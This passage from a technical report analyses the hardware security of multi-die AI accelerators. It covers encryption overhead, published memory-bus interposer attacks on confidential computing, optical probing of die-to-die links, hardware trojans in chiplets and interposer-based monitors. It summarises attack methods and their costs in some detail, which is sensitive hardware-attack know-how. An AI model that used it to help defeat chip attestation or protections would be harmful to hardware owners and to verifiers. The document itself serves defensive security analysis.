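### What encryption costs in computing power

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an Nvidia H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its traffic. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds of four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte, and they add half as much again for the tag. With bandwidth $B$ in bytes per second and $R$ operations per second, the share is

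$$\frac{75\,B}{R}$$

The H100 performs $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ eight-bit operations a second. The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, but using PCIe's 128 gigabytes a second gives the stated result.

NVIDIA's Rubin, a newer accelerator, performs $1.75 \times 10^{16}$ eight-bit operations a second and has about 20 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, calculated from NVIDIA's totals for 40,000 processors. The reseller WWT gives 3.6 terabytes a second for NVLink, which connects the processors to one another.

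The memory figure covers connections to the memory stacks inside the package, and the NVLink figure covers connections that leave the package, so neither describes a link between two compute dies. A UCIe 3.0 connection with 64 data wires each way, at 64 billion transfers a second, carries 512 gigabytes a second in each direction. Ten of these would carry 10.2 terabytes a second in total, close to the 10 that Nvidia advertises between the two compute dies of Blackwell, Rubin's predecessor. One compute die has to encrypt every byte and the other has to decrypt it, which doubles the processing required.

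| Traffic | Bandwidth per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| H100, NVLink | 900 GB | 3% |
| H100, memory | 3 TB | 11% |
| Rubin, NVLink | 3.6 TB | 1.5% |
| Rubin, memory | 20 TB | 9% |
| Ten UCIe 3.0 connections between two dies with Rubin's computing power | 10.2 TB | 9% |

These percentages only indicate scale. The operation counts come from circuits that multiply matrices and are poorly suited to AES, so no designer would use them to encrypt the traffic.

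A dedicated encryption circuit can accept a new 16-byte block on every clock cycle, so at 2 gigahertz it handles 32 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one UCIe connection needs 32 circuits on each die, 16 for each direction, and ten connections need 320. If each circuit occupied 0.01 square millimetres, an assumed but plausible size, all 320 would take up about 3 square millimetres. That is less than half a percent of the area of a die near the reticle limit, and the accelerator would lose none of its arithmetic capacity.

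Petrie and Aarne also describe a less demanding option, authenticating only a random sample of the traffic. If a die checks 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters 500, the chance of catching at least one is 99% ($1-0.99^{500}$). The attacker must not be able to predict the sample, and sampling does not keep the traffic confidential. It is better suited to detecting sustained cheating than to protecting a single critical command.

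### Energy and delay

Energy is the stronger objection inside a package. Suppose, using illustrative round numbers, that it takes 0.3 picojoules to move a bit between neighbouring dies, 5 picojoules to move it across a circuit board, and 0.3 picojoules each to encrypt and decrypt it. Encryption would then add 12% to the energy used by the board-level link but triple the energy used by the die-to-die link. At 10.2 terabytes a second, the added power is about 49 watts, or 4% of the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne give for an Nvidia B200. An integrator could accommodate that, but would give up much of the efficiency that makes short links attractive.

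Delay is easier to manage. Fourteen rounds of AES at one round per cycle take 7 nanoseconds at 2 gigahertz, which may be longer than the crossing takes. But the keystream depends only on the key and the count, so both dies can compute it before the data arrives, as Petrie and Aarne point out. That leaves only the exclusive-or on the critical path. In containment mode, the receiver must also wait for the whole group and its tag to arrive, then spend a few cycles finishing the check. At 512 gigabytes a second, a group of 320 bytes arrives in 0.6 nanoseconds and a group of 8 kilobytes in 16 nanoseconds.

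A poor implementation can add far more overhead than the cipher. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100's main source of overhead was staging encrypted PCIe transfers in an intermediate buffer, which IDE would avoid. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on Blackwell in its own test with the language model Qwen 3.5. That result is weak evidence about the busiest connections, because Blackwell probably doesn't encrypt its memory traffic.

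### What happened to encrypted server memory

Memory is harder to protect than a link. A link needs one count for each direction, but a processor may read any block of memory at any time, so it needs an up-to-date count for every block. One terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes. At eight bytes each, the counts would fill 137 gigabytes, far too much to keep on the processor. They would have to be stored in the same exposed memory, so they would need protection too.

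Makers of server processors gave up freshness to avoid this. Their confidential computing features, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, encrypt a cloud customer's memory so that the cloud provider cannot read it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) traces the change to Intel's effort to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The newer designs use AES-XTS, which uses the memory address instead of a count. Identical data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains.

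In 2025, researchers showed three times that cheap equipment could exploit this. Each attack used a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The researchers call this board an interposer, but it is unrelated to the silicon interposer under a package's dies.

| Attack | Memory type | What the board does | Reported cost | Affected protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | About $1,000 | SGX |
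| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses, so old data can return | Under $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes, so old data remains | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail only record traffic, without altering it. Because the ciphertext repeats, an attacker can build a dictionary that links encrypted values to known contents. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false attestations for unprotected software. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which demonstrated the relay attack on a die's identity. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for intercepting traffic at around $170,000.

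Battering RAM is a replay attack that uses a board. Its developers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the board behaves normally until someone flips a switch, after which it can corrupt or replay encrypted memory. The processor decrypts the old data without an error because AES-XTS doesn't check whether data is current.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel said that AES-XTS offers no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical access, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors to counter attacks that redirect addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company would not provide mitigations. According to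 Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could change the encryption circuits in existing processors.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a board that makes the memory module reject a write and hides the rejection from the processor. The researchers used it on TDX to overwrite the launch measurement, the hash that shows which software a virtual machine started with. A virtual machine with a backdoor then passed attestation as a trusted one, even in Intel's stronger integrity mode. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the board. Intel and AMD again called the attack out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

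Other attacks in 2026 needed no board. AMD's Infinity Fabric carries traffic between the dies of its server processors, and an attack called Fabricked corrupts its routing at start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked succeeded every time, without physical access. AMD accepted this one as a flaw and patched it. *Mior* (2026) then corrupted the routing again, sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controlled.

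The routing attacks matter for multi-die packages even though they have not been demonstrated on hardware. Encrypting each link separately would not stop them, because a misdirected write would be encrypted on every link and still reach the wrong destination. The sender and the intended receiver would need to share a key that the routers between them do not have.

### What current accelerators encrypt

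Nvidia's protection mostly covers traffic that leaves the package. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 encrypts PCIe transfers but leaves NVLink and memory unprotected. Blackwell added NVLink encryption, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell processors encrypt their stacked memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the Blackwell B100 does, but no cloud provider offered the B100 in a confidential configuration at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) says that both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation, control access to the memory but store model weights there unencrypted. The later account is more convincing because it also gives a reason for the design, which is that the processor reads the weights constantly and encrypting them would add prohibitive overhead. Neither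 account is Nvidia's own, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) says that Nvidia discloses too little for outsiders to assess its protections.

Nvidia encrypts traffic to external memory, which sits outside the package, on one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, according to its release notes. For the newer Vera Rubin system, VentureBeat writes that Nvidia encrypts every bus across the processors and NVLink. That description is of a rack of separate packages, and it doesn't make clear whether the two compute dies inside each Rubin encrypt what they send each other. AMD's optional AES-256-GCM unit also protects links between accelerators.

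AMD's Versal Premium Gen2 is an exception. This reconfigurable chip is aimed at industrial, military and data-centre equipment and can have ordinary (unstacked) memory in its package. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AMD keeps this memory encrypted at all times. AMD's presentation also lists AES-GCM with rolling counters to block replay, though the report does not make clear whether this covers the in-package memory. The example shows that customers will pay for such protection when they expect physical attacks. Because the chip's memory is much slower than an AI accelerator's, it does not show that encryption would have low overhead at 20 terabytes a second.

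Stacked memory has an advantage over the modules in a server because the logic die at the base of each stack could hold a key and keep a count. The processor and the base die could then treat their connection as an ordinary link protected by AES-GCM, without needing billions of counts. *YAVIN* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for small devices, with trusted circuits in both the processor and the memory and an untrusted connection between them. The memory maker would have to add these circuits, and the stack's contents would remain unencrypted behind the base die.

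### Why makers treat the package as a safe boundary

A memory module plugs into a slot, so an attacker can insert a board between them in minutes. Stacked memory has no slot, and its wires run under the dies, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach them. Makers also design these protections mainly for cloud customers, who worry more about a provider's software and staff than about laboratory attacks. Because the risk is low and encryption uses a lot of energy, leaving the traffic unencrypted is a reasonable commercial choice.

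Treating the package as a safe boundary is less reasonable when the owner is the adversary. The makers' threat models exclude even the much easier attacks on memory modules, so an owner who opens a package is well outside them. The argument for the boundary is that an attack would cost too much. The same argument applied to server memory until Chuang and colleagues replaced $170,000 of equipment with second-hand parts for under $1,000.

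## Can an attacker reach the wiring inside a package?

An attacker can slip a board under a server's memory module, but inserting a device between the dies of a finished package would be extremely difficult. Reading the signals between dies is easier because infrared light passes through silicon. In 2024, researchers used a laser microscope to read individual die-to-die wires on a commercial three-die chip.

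### From solder balls to hybrid bonds

The copper traces on a circuit board are typically a tenth of a millimetre wide or more, so a skilled technician can solder a thin wire to one by hand. Connections are much denser closer to the dies. *HexaMesh* (2022) gives typical pitches (the distance between centres of neighbouring connections) for three kinds of solder joint. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) covers hybrid bonds, the direct copper joints that AMD uses between its compute and cache dies.

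| Connection | What it joins | Pitch | Connections per square millimetre, in a full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder ball | Package and circuit board | 500–1,000 µm | 1–4 |
| Package bump | Interposer and substrate | 150–200 µm | 25–44 |
| Microbump | Die and interposer | 30–60 µm | 280–1,100 |
| Hybrid bond | Two stacked dies | 10 µm down to 1.6 µm | 10,000–390,000 |

The wires inside an interposer are also very fine. The three-die chip from the 2024 experiment has 17,280 wires crossing a boundary 26 millimetres long, or about 665 per millimetre. They would be 1.5 micrometres apart in a single layer, though the interposer has several.

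### Inserting a device between dies

A tap between a die and the interposer would be a thin piece of silicon with matching contacts on both faces. A die of 800 square millimetres, fully covered with microbumps 45 micrometres apart, has about 395,000 of them. The tap would have to pass nearly all of these connections through, including those that carry hundreds of amperes of supply current, without noticeably delaying the signals. It would also raise the die above its neighbours, so the lid would no longer fit properly.

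Even manufacturers have trouble probing connections this small. The UCIe Consortium writes that engineers can probe ordinary bumps when they test a die before assembly, but cannot probe microbumps, especially as the pitch approaches 25 micrometres.

Dies joined by hybrid bonds are even harder to get between. The bonds contain no solder, so the heating that reportedly frees memory stacks would not separate them. An attacker who did separate the dies would need a bonding machine as good as the manufacturer's. *YAP+* (2025) puts the alignment accuracy of current machines at 50 nanometres. Even with that accuracy, its model predicts a noticeable drop in the share of good parts as the bond pitch shrinks from 1 micrometre to 0.3.

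Silicon bridges are no easier to tap, because each lies under the edges of two dies and an attacker would have to lift both. The firm that makes the bridge or interposer avoids these obstacles because it can add a hidden branch to the layout before assembly. Insertion is therefore mainly a threat from suppliers, and much less from owners.

However, an owner might not need to put the package back together. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025) describes a weakness in the company's multi-die FPGAs, which treat the wires between dies as internal. Someone who takes the package apart and reaches the microbumps can read out, unencrypted, the configuration data that defines the chip's circuits. AMD believes its recommended mitigation prevents this. The case shows the danger of assuming that nobody can reach the internal wires,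 because designers may then omit checks they would build into an external connection.

### Needles, ion beams and light

Contact probing measures the voltage on a wire by touching a fine metal needle to exposed metal. The needle picks up every value, even one that occurs only once, but each needle covers only one wire. In a finished package, the microbumps sit between the die and the interposer, so an attacker has to remove material to reach them.

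A focused ion beam can remove that material with nanometre precision. It can also deposit metal, so a laboratory can cut a buried wire or connect it to something else. IOActive (2025), a security firm, used an ion beam to help extract data from a mass-market microcontroller made on a 40-nanometre process. The attack took one day of preparation and a few hours of beam time. After practising on blank chips, the team needed only one target chip.

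Optical probing works from the back of the die. The dies on an interposer lie face down, with their transistors towards the interposer and plain silicon towards the lid. Once the lid is off, a microscope can shine near-infrared light through the silicon onto the transistors. Their electrical activity slightly changes the reflected light, so the microscope can show which circuits are switching or follow the signal at one point. The technique cannot measure the voltage on a metal wire, but an attacker can use it to observe the transistors that drive the wire.

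This works only while the chip is running, and the signal is so faint that the attacker usually has to average it over many repetitions. *Electrons vs. Photons* (2023) notes that attackers cannot always make a circuit repeat itself as needed.

| Method | Equipment | Relative cost | Risk to the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact probing | Needles and a microscope | Lowest, if the metal is already exposed | High on fine wiring, which needles can scratch or short-circuit |
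| Ion-beam editing | Focused ion beam | High, often around a million dollars for a new machine | High, because the beam removes material |
| Optical probing | Laser scanning microscope | High, at a similar price | Low once the lid is off, apart from overheating |

Renting both kinds of machine from failure-analysis laboratories, which already own them, greatly reduces the cost of a single attack. The attacker also may not need to thin the silicon for optical probing. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes thinning as part of such attacks, but *Trojan Awakener* (2021) found it unnecessary. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) argues that optical probing of face-down chips therefore counts as non-invasive, while Knechtel and colleagues call it semi-invasive.

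### Reading the links of a three-die chip

In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), Deric, Mitard and colleagues report what they believe is the first optical probing of die-to-die links. They tested an AMD VU9P, an FPGA with three 16-nanometre dies on a passive interposer. They removed its heat sink and lid and examined it with a commercial failure-analysis microscope.

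The experiment exploited the size of the link drivers, the transistors that push signals out of a die. A driver has to charge a microbump and several millimetres of interposer wire, so designers make it much larger than an ordinary logic transistor. Size matters because the microscope cannot focus its light to a perfect point. The smallest spot is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}} = \frac{1.3\ \text{µm}}{2 \times 0.86} \approx 0.76\ \text{µm},$$

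where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Ordinary transistors on a 16-nanometre die are only about a tenth of a micrometre apart, so several fit in one spot. Scanning in smaller steps recovers some finer detail, but large drivers still give a cleaner signal.

The researchers needed a couple of hours to find the drivers they wanted on an unfamiliar chip. After that, they could recognise the regular columns of drivers by eye within minutes. They then recovered the waveforms on individual wires and compared them with signals from ordinary logic on the same die.

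| Target | Signal-to-noise ratio, 5 repetitions averaged | Signal-to-noise ratio, 100 repetitions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Die-to-die link driver | 11.2 | 34.1 |

Splitting a processor into dies therefore gives an attacker drivers that are easier to find and read than the logic around them. Newer manufacturing processes may increase this difference, because they shrink ordinary transistors while a driver must still charge a bump and a wire. Hybrid bonds have the opposite effect, because they are so short that they should need much smaller drivers, and because the upper die covers the back or face of the one below.

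The experiment used test patterns that the researchers had generated, so the study does not show the theft of a real secret. The signals used to locate the drivers switched at 100 megahertz, whereas each wire of a UCIe 3.0 link can carry 64 billion transfers a second. An FPGA also makes the search easier, because its user can switch on circuits at chosen places as landmarks. Deric and colleagues argue that an attacker could do much the same on a fixed chip by studying a practice unit and controlling its inputs.

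Heat is a bigger problem on an accelerator. Without its heat sink, the idle FPGA ran at 65 to 75°C, almost 40 degrees hotter than usual, and the researchers moved some of the work to a second board to keep it from overheating. An accelerator that draws more than a thousand watts could not train a model without its heat sink. But it exchanges keys and firmware at start-up, when its arithmetic circuits can be nearly idle, so the need for cooling protects those secrets less than it protects the traffic of a full workload.

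Some data is also better protected than other data because the attacker needs it to cross a link repeatedly. A user's message may cross only once. If a fixed key crosses at every start, the owner can repeat it as often as needed by resetting the device. Model weights also repeat, but reading them would require very long recordings at hundreds of drivers, one after another, while a key may have only 256 bits.

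### Detecting or confusing the microscope

The laser warms the driver and slows its signal slightly. Deric and colleagues measured an added delay of 0.79 picoseconds at full power, about 3% of the 27 picoseconds that Deric and Holcomb had estimated for a contact probe. The delay builds up over about a second, much as it would if nearby circuits became busier, and an attacker can reduce it further by turning down the laser. A sensor that could detect a contact probe would therefore be unreliable for detecting a laser.

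Deric and colleagues propose masking the data instead. The sending die combines each data bit $d$ with a fresh random bit $r$ and transmits $d \oplus r$, along with $r$ so that the receiver can undo the mask. If the attacker resets the chip and averages a hundred runs, the masked bit is 1 in about half of them whatever $d$ is, so the attacker learns nothing from the average.

Masking is much simpler than encryption but weaker, because anyone who captures both bits in the same run can recover the data. Two contact probes could do that, though the delay sensor has a better chance of detecting them. AES-GCM with a new key at every start also varies the traffic between runs, but it doesn't send the key over the same link.

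### AMD's older FPGAs and its threat model

Optical probing has repeatedly defeated the encryption on AMD's 7-series FPGAs, an older family. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues recovered the decrypted configuration of one of these chips in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017). Two further attacks became public in 2026.

The first attack exploited a reliability check, in which the chip regularly rereads its configuration memory to find bits that radiation has flipped. The check works on decrypted data and provides the repetition that optical probing needs. In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) used it to reconstruct the complete circuit design, but they could not recover data that changes while the chip runs, because the check does not cover it.

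AMD's bulletin *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) confirms that an attacker could recover decrypted configuration data this way. TechRadar links the bulletin to *Leakback CRC*, but AMD credits different researchers, so two teams may have found the weakness independently.

AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) followed in September and concerns designs that decrypt part of a configuration in the FPGA's own logic, then load it through an internal port while the chip is running. The researcher Antonio Saavedra read the decrypted data as it crossed that port on an Artix-7 chip. AMD believes other 7-series and Zynq-7000 devices used in this way are in principle exposed in the same way.

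In both bulletins, AMD places the attacks outside its threat model, the set of attackers a product is meant to withstand. In the September bulletin, it tells customers to treat physical possession of the device as "out-of-scope for bitstream-confidentiality guarantees". It advises those at higher risk to use tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or coatings that make the die harder to reach. AMD has since announced a chip with a protective die on its back.

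Locking the device away does not help when its owner is the adversary. The attacks are weaker evidence about current accelerators because they targeted circuits inside older FPGAs, where ordinary logic is larger and easier to read than on a modern die.

### One secret or thousands

The first attack on a product usually takes far longer than the next one, because most of the work goes into finding the right place to look. According to a lecture from TU Graz (2021), the 2017 attack took about ten days of work, of which acquiring the data took only 43 minutes. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018) reports a similar pattern on a newer 20-nanometre FPGA. It estimates that an attacker needs less than seven hours to locate the key storage, and can then read the key in a single measurement with the chip switched off.

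If $F$ is the one-time cost of developing an attack and $v$ is the cost of carrying it out on one device, defeating $n$ devices costs

$$F + v \ \text{ if they share the secret,} \qquad F + nv \ \text{ if each has its own.}$$

For an owner with 10,000 accelerators, the measurements alone, at 43 minutes each, would occupy one microscope day and night for about 300 days. A state or a large firm could manage that with a few machines. At IOActive's pace of one day per chip, preparation would take about 40 person-years, plus beam time. Both estimates are based on work on simpler chips, and neither includes restoring the lid and cooling. Broken hardware could cost more than the laboratory work. If each accelerator were worth $30,000 and the process ruined 5% of them, the losses would average $1,500 per accelerator.

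| What the attacker wants | Do devices share it? | What one successful attack gives |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's layout and the messages on its links | Yes, across a product line | A map for every later attack |
| A firmware decryption key | Often, if the vendor sends everyone the same encrypted file | The firmware for every device that uses the key |
| A device secret or PUF response | No | The identity of one device |
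| A key for one link | No, and it should change at every start | One session's traffic |
| The vendor's private signing key | It is never in the package | Nothing, because no probe can find it there |

Shared keys are especially dangerous when they also let an attacker alter what a device loads. Semiconductor Engineering's *An End-to-End Bitstream Tamper Attack Against Flip-Chip FPGAs* describes how researchers read an FPGA's key with failure-analysis equipment and then used the key to tamper with the chip's configuration. If a manufacturer had put that key in every unit, someone in the supply chain could alter all of them without opening another package.

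Giving each accelerator its own secrets removes that shortcut, provided that verifiers expect a different certificate from each one.

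## Can a package be safe if one of its dies is malicious?

A malicious die can pass every identity check, and it is already connected to the wiring inside the package. An integrator can limit which memory the die reads or changes by placing monitoring circuits between it and the rest of the package, but these circuits cannot make the die's own calculations correct.

### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that detects a particular condition, such as a certain value on a bus. The payload is the circuit that does the harm, for instance by leaking a key, corrupting a result or stopping the die. Until the trigger fires, the die behaves like one without a trojan.

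If the trigger in a compute die responds to one specific 64-bit value, a tester applying a billion random values a second would have about a one in five million chance of hitting it in an hour. The extra circuitry is also hard to notice because it is so small. Recognising a 64-bit value takes roughly a hundred logic cells, the standard building blocks of a digital circuit. The eight-core test die laid out in *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs and Study of RISC-V Architecture* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) has about 924,000. A hundred more would barely change its leakage current, which already varies from die to die.

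A tester also needs a trustworthy description of what the die should do. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022) points out that a reference model from a dishonest vendor may contain the trojan too. Comparing electron microscope images of the die with its layout has the same weakness if that vendor supplies the layout.

Software that looks for trojans in a chip's design code has done well in research tests. Knechtel and colleagues report that a detector called TrojanLoC reached an F1-score of 99%, a measure that combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct. They also describe TrojanGYM, which rewrote trojans until they evaded a different kind of detector 83% of the time. This suggests that an attacker who can practise against a detector may learn to avoid it, though it doesn't show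 that TrojanLoC would fail.

The larger problem for an integrator is that it usually doesn't get the design code for the finished chiplets it buys. A foundry could also add a trojan after the code has passed inspection. Knechtel and colleagues also say that nobody has yet tailored language-model tools of this kind to multi-die systems.

### What a malicious die can do to its neighbours

If the example accelerator's bought-in input/output die contained a trojan, it could attack the other dies in several ways.

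| Attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Snooping | The input/output die copies data meant for a compute die |
| Spoofing | It requests data from memory under a compute die's identifier |
| Altering | It changes a compute die's result on the way out |
| Diverting | It sends one die's data to another |

On a passive interposer, the wiring limits these attacks. For example, if the memory stacks connect directly to the compute dies, the input/output die never handles the traffic between them. Dies that share memory lose some of this protection, because a malicious die can affect data that never passes through it.

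### How a die can change memory it may not use

Processor cores keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If two cores have copies of the same value and one changes its copy, the other copy becomes out of date. A cache coherence protocol prevents this. Before a core writes, it requests exclusive ownership of that piece of memory from a directory. The directory sends the other cores messages to discard their copies, waits for them to confirm, and then grants ownership. The core later sends the changed data back to main memory.

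The cache coherence protocol doesn't check whether a core has permission to use the memory it requests. The operating system sets permissions, and each core enforces them on its own software before a request reaches the cache. A trojan in the cache controller acts after that check, so it can send the directory a valid request for any address.

Chacon and colleagues tested this in gem5, a hardware simulator, on a 64-core processor with eight chiplets. The trojan obtained ownership of data that belonged to a program on another chiplet and hid the replies from its own core. It then returned a false value as if that core had changed the data. The victim program had written a 1 and read back a 5. All the messages to the directory followed the protocol, so neither the directory nor the software raised an error.

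The simulation used MOESI Hammer, a protocol found in many AMD processors, but Chacon and colleagues argue that the attack would also work with other protocols. The attack requires coherent shared memory, so dies that exchange data only through explicit transfers would not be vulnerable.

Coherence messages can also carry stolen data from one die to another. In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems*, Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack called GETXspy, in which a malicious program runs on an otherwise clean die. The program encodes the data by writing to one group of addresses for 0 and another for 1. The directory broadcasts the write requests to every die, so a trojan on another die can read the pattern.

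This channel carried 4.22 megabits a second while using 0.013% of the network's bandwidth. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about 60 microseconds to send, and 100 gigabytes of model weights would take about two days. Encrypting the links would not help, because the die with the trojan is a legitimate recipient of the broadcasts and has the keys to decrypt them.

### Hiding the wiring from the foundry

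Split manufacturing is meant to make trojans harder to target. One foundry makes the dies, and a trusted one makes the interposer that connects them. The first foundry never receives the interposer's layout, so it can't easily tell what a die's connections lead to or which circuit would be the best target. Williams and colleagues add that an active interposer can hide some of the logic as well as the wiring.

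This works best for a custom design whose connections reveal little about their purpose. A foundry can recognise a memory die or a standard UCIe link without seeing the interposer, and a trojan in a cache controller can obtain useful addresses from the messages it receives. Once the accelerator is on sale, the foundry could also buy one and trace the wiring before making the next batch.

Tashdid and colleagues object that split manufacturing depends on a trusted foundry, which makes it hard to scale and lowers yield. Williams and colleagues cite two studies that use machine learning to attack it. Split manufacturing may stop some targeted trojans, but the integrator still needs a way to contain the others.

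### A security chiplet as the authority

One way to contain a malicious die is to have the security chiplet control which dies may communicate, but it can act only on the information that reaches it. In the example accelerator, it would not detect a coherence attack directly between the input/output die and the memory.

The integrator could instead route all traffic through the security chiplet. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) describes this option for passive interposers but says it may limit bandwidth. The limit would be severe in an AI accelerator. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, exchanges roughly 20 terabytes a second with its memory. To carry that traffic, the security chiplet would need about 20 UCIe 3.0 connections on the memory side and another 20 on the compute side, each with 64 wires in each direction.

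A security chiplet may itself contain a trojan. The integrator could have a trusted foundry make it, but would then need trusted sources for both that chiplet and the interposer. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) argue in *2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets* that this could cancel the savings from buying chiplets on the open market.

### Monitors in the interposer

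Nabeel and colleagues make an active interposer the root of trust. The chiplets can come from anyone, but a trusted foundry makes the interposer, which contains the network that connects the chiplets and the circuits that monitor it. All messages between chiplets must pass through this network. A chiplet can't disable the monitoring circuits because they are on a different piece of silicon.

The network alone prevents some attacks. It delivers each message only to its destination, so other chiplets cannot read or alter it on the way. The interposer also attaches the sender's identifier to each message, based on the port it came through, so a malicious chiplet cannot impersonate another.

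| | Transaction monitor | Coherence message checker |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Between each memory and the interposer's bus | On each chiplet's link into the interposer, and at each memory controller |
| What it compares | Sender, address, type of access and sometimes the data itself, against a list of policies | Sender, destination, message type and address, against a table of permissions |
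| What it blocks | Reads and writes that no policy allows, and writes of restricted data | Forged or forbidden messages, and broadcasts to chiplets without access |

A transaction monitor refuses any request that doesn't match a policy. In one of the 2019 simulations, a policy confined a core to a 32-kilobyte region. When the core requested an address outside it, the monitor dropped the request and returned an error. In the 2020 design, a refusal takes as long as an approval, and the error message is always the same. A malicious core therefore can't use the errors to tell protected memory from unused memory.

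Monitors can also block particular data. For example, a policy might prevent a core from writing a certain secret key into shared memory, where other dies could read it. This mainly catches accidents and crude attacks, because the monitor matches only the exact value. A trojan that flipped every bit of the key before writing it would presumably evade the check.

Transaction monitors cannot interpret coherence messages, so Chacon and colleagues designed separate checkers for them. Their 2021 design divides four gigabytes of memory into 64 regions. A table uses two bits per region for each chiplet to record whether that chiplet has no access, read-only access or full access. With eight chiplets, the table needs only 1,024 bits. If a chiplet requests ownership of data in a forbidden region, the checker on its link stops the request before it reaches the directory.

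The checkers at the memory controllers prevent eavesdropping on broadcasts. A chiplet without access to a region can't legitimately have a copy of anything in it, so it doesn't need to receive requests to discard copies. The checker withholds these requests and answers the requesting core in the chiplet's place. When the researchers repeated GETXspy with the checkers in place, the trojan received none of the signals.

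A forbidden message from a chiplet stops the entire system. Chacon and colleagues chose this response because isolating one chiplet safely would require significant changes to the coherence protocol. Stopping the system protects the data, but a trojan could also shut down the accelerator at any time by sending one bad request.

### What the reported costs measure

In their June 2026 review, Williams and colleagues report that these defences have modest overhead and even save silicon. However, they helped create the designs they review. The August review by Knechtel and colleagues repeats the figures, but it has several of the same authors. The figures also come from two different designs.

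| Reported figure | What the researchers measured | Monitoring in that design |
|---|---|---|
| About 4% slower | Average for SPEC 2006 test programs, each running on one core of a simulated 64-core system | Coherence message checkers |
| 2.68% utilisation | Share of the interposer's area filled with logic, in a 64-core layout | Address and data monitors only |
| 18.5% less silicon | Area of the interposer, compared with a passive one without security | Address and data monitors only |

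Slowdowns in the 2021 simulations varied widely around the 4% average. Three programs showed little or no slowdown, but sphinx3 ran about 27% slower because it failed to find data in its second-level cache about 68% of the time, which sent far more of its requests through the checkers. Adding buffer channels to the network reduced the average slowdown to about 2%. When two programs ran at once, performance ranged from 5% worse to 6% better, with the gains coming from the checkers' removal of unnecessary broadcasts.

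An AI accelerator would probably behave more like sphinx3 than like the average program, because it constantly reads model weights from memory. It would also need much more checking capacity. If Rubin's 20 terabytes a second arrived in 64-byte requests, there would be about 310 billion requests a second. Handling them at the simulated interposer's 250 megahertz would take about 1,250 checkers, even if each finished one request per cycle. The simulated interposer had only 12 checkers, though adding more might be possible because the tables are small.

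Low utilisation matters because a defect in an empty part of the interposer is less likely to ruin it. The 2.68% includes network routers and voltage regulators as well as monitors. Park and colleagues used a 65-nanometre process for this interposer and a newer 28-nanometre process for the processor dies. They also cite a working 96-core prototype from the French research institute CEA-Leti, built on a 65-nanometre active interposer. The prototype shows that such interposers are practical to make, but Park and colleagues do not list security monitors among its features.

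Moving the network and voltage regulators into the interposer saves silicon by leaving fewer dies on top. Park and colleagues reduced the interposer by 18.5%, from 10.8 by 10.8 millimetres to 8.8 by 10.8. Williams and colleagues describe this 18.5% as a reduction in the whole system's silicon, but the listed dimensions of all the dies and the interposer give a total reduction of about 13%.

The reported 3.2% power saving is also for the interposer. The system's total current fell by less than 1%. In both comparisons, the secured design has an active interposer and the unsecured one has a passive interposer, so neither comparison isolates the overhead of the monitors.

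The 2019 study does isolate the effect of the monitors, because both of its versions have active interposers. Adding the monitors raised power use by 14% and more than doubled the area of the interposer's logic. Those percentages are high partly because the test system used 64 very small processor cores. A large accelerator uses far more power for computation, so the monitors could add a much smaller percentage to its power use.

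### Who still has to be trustworthy

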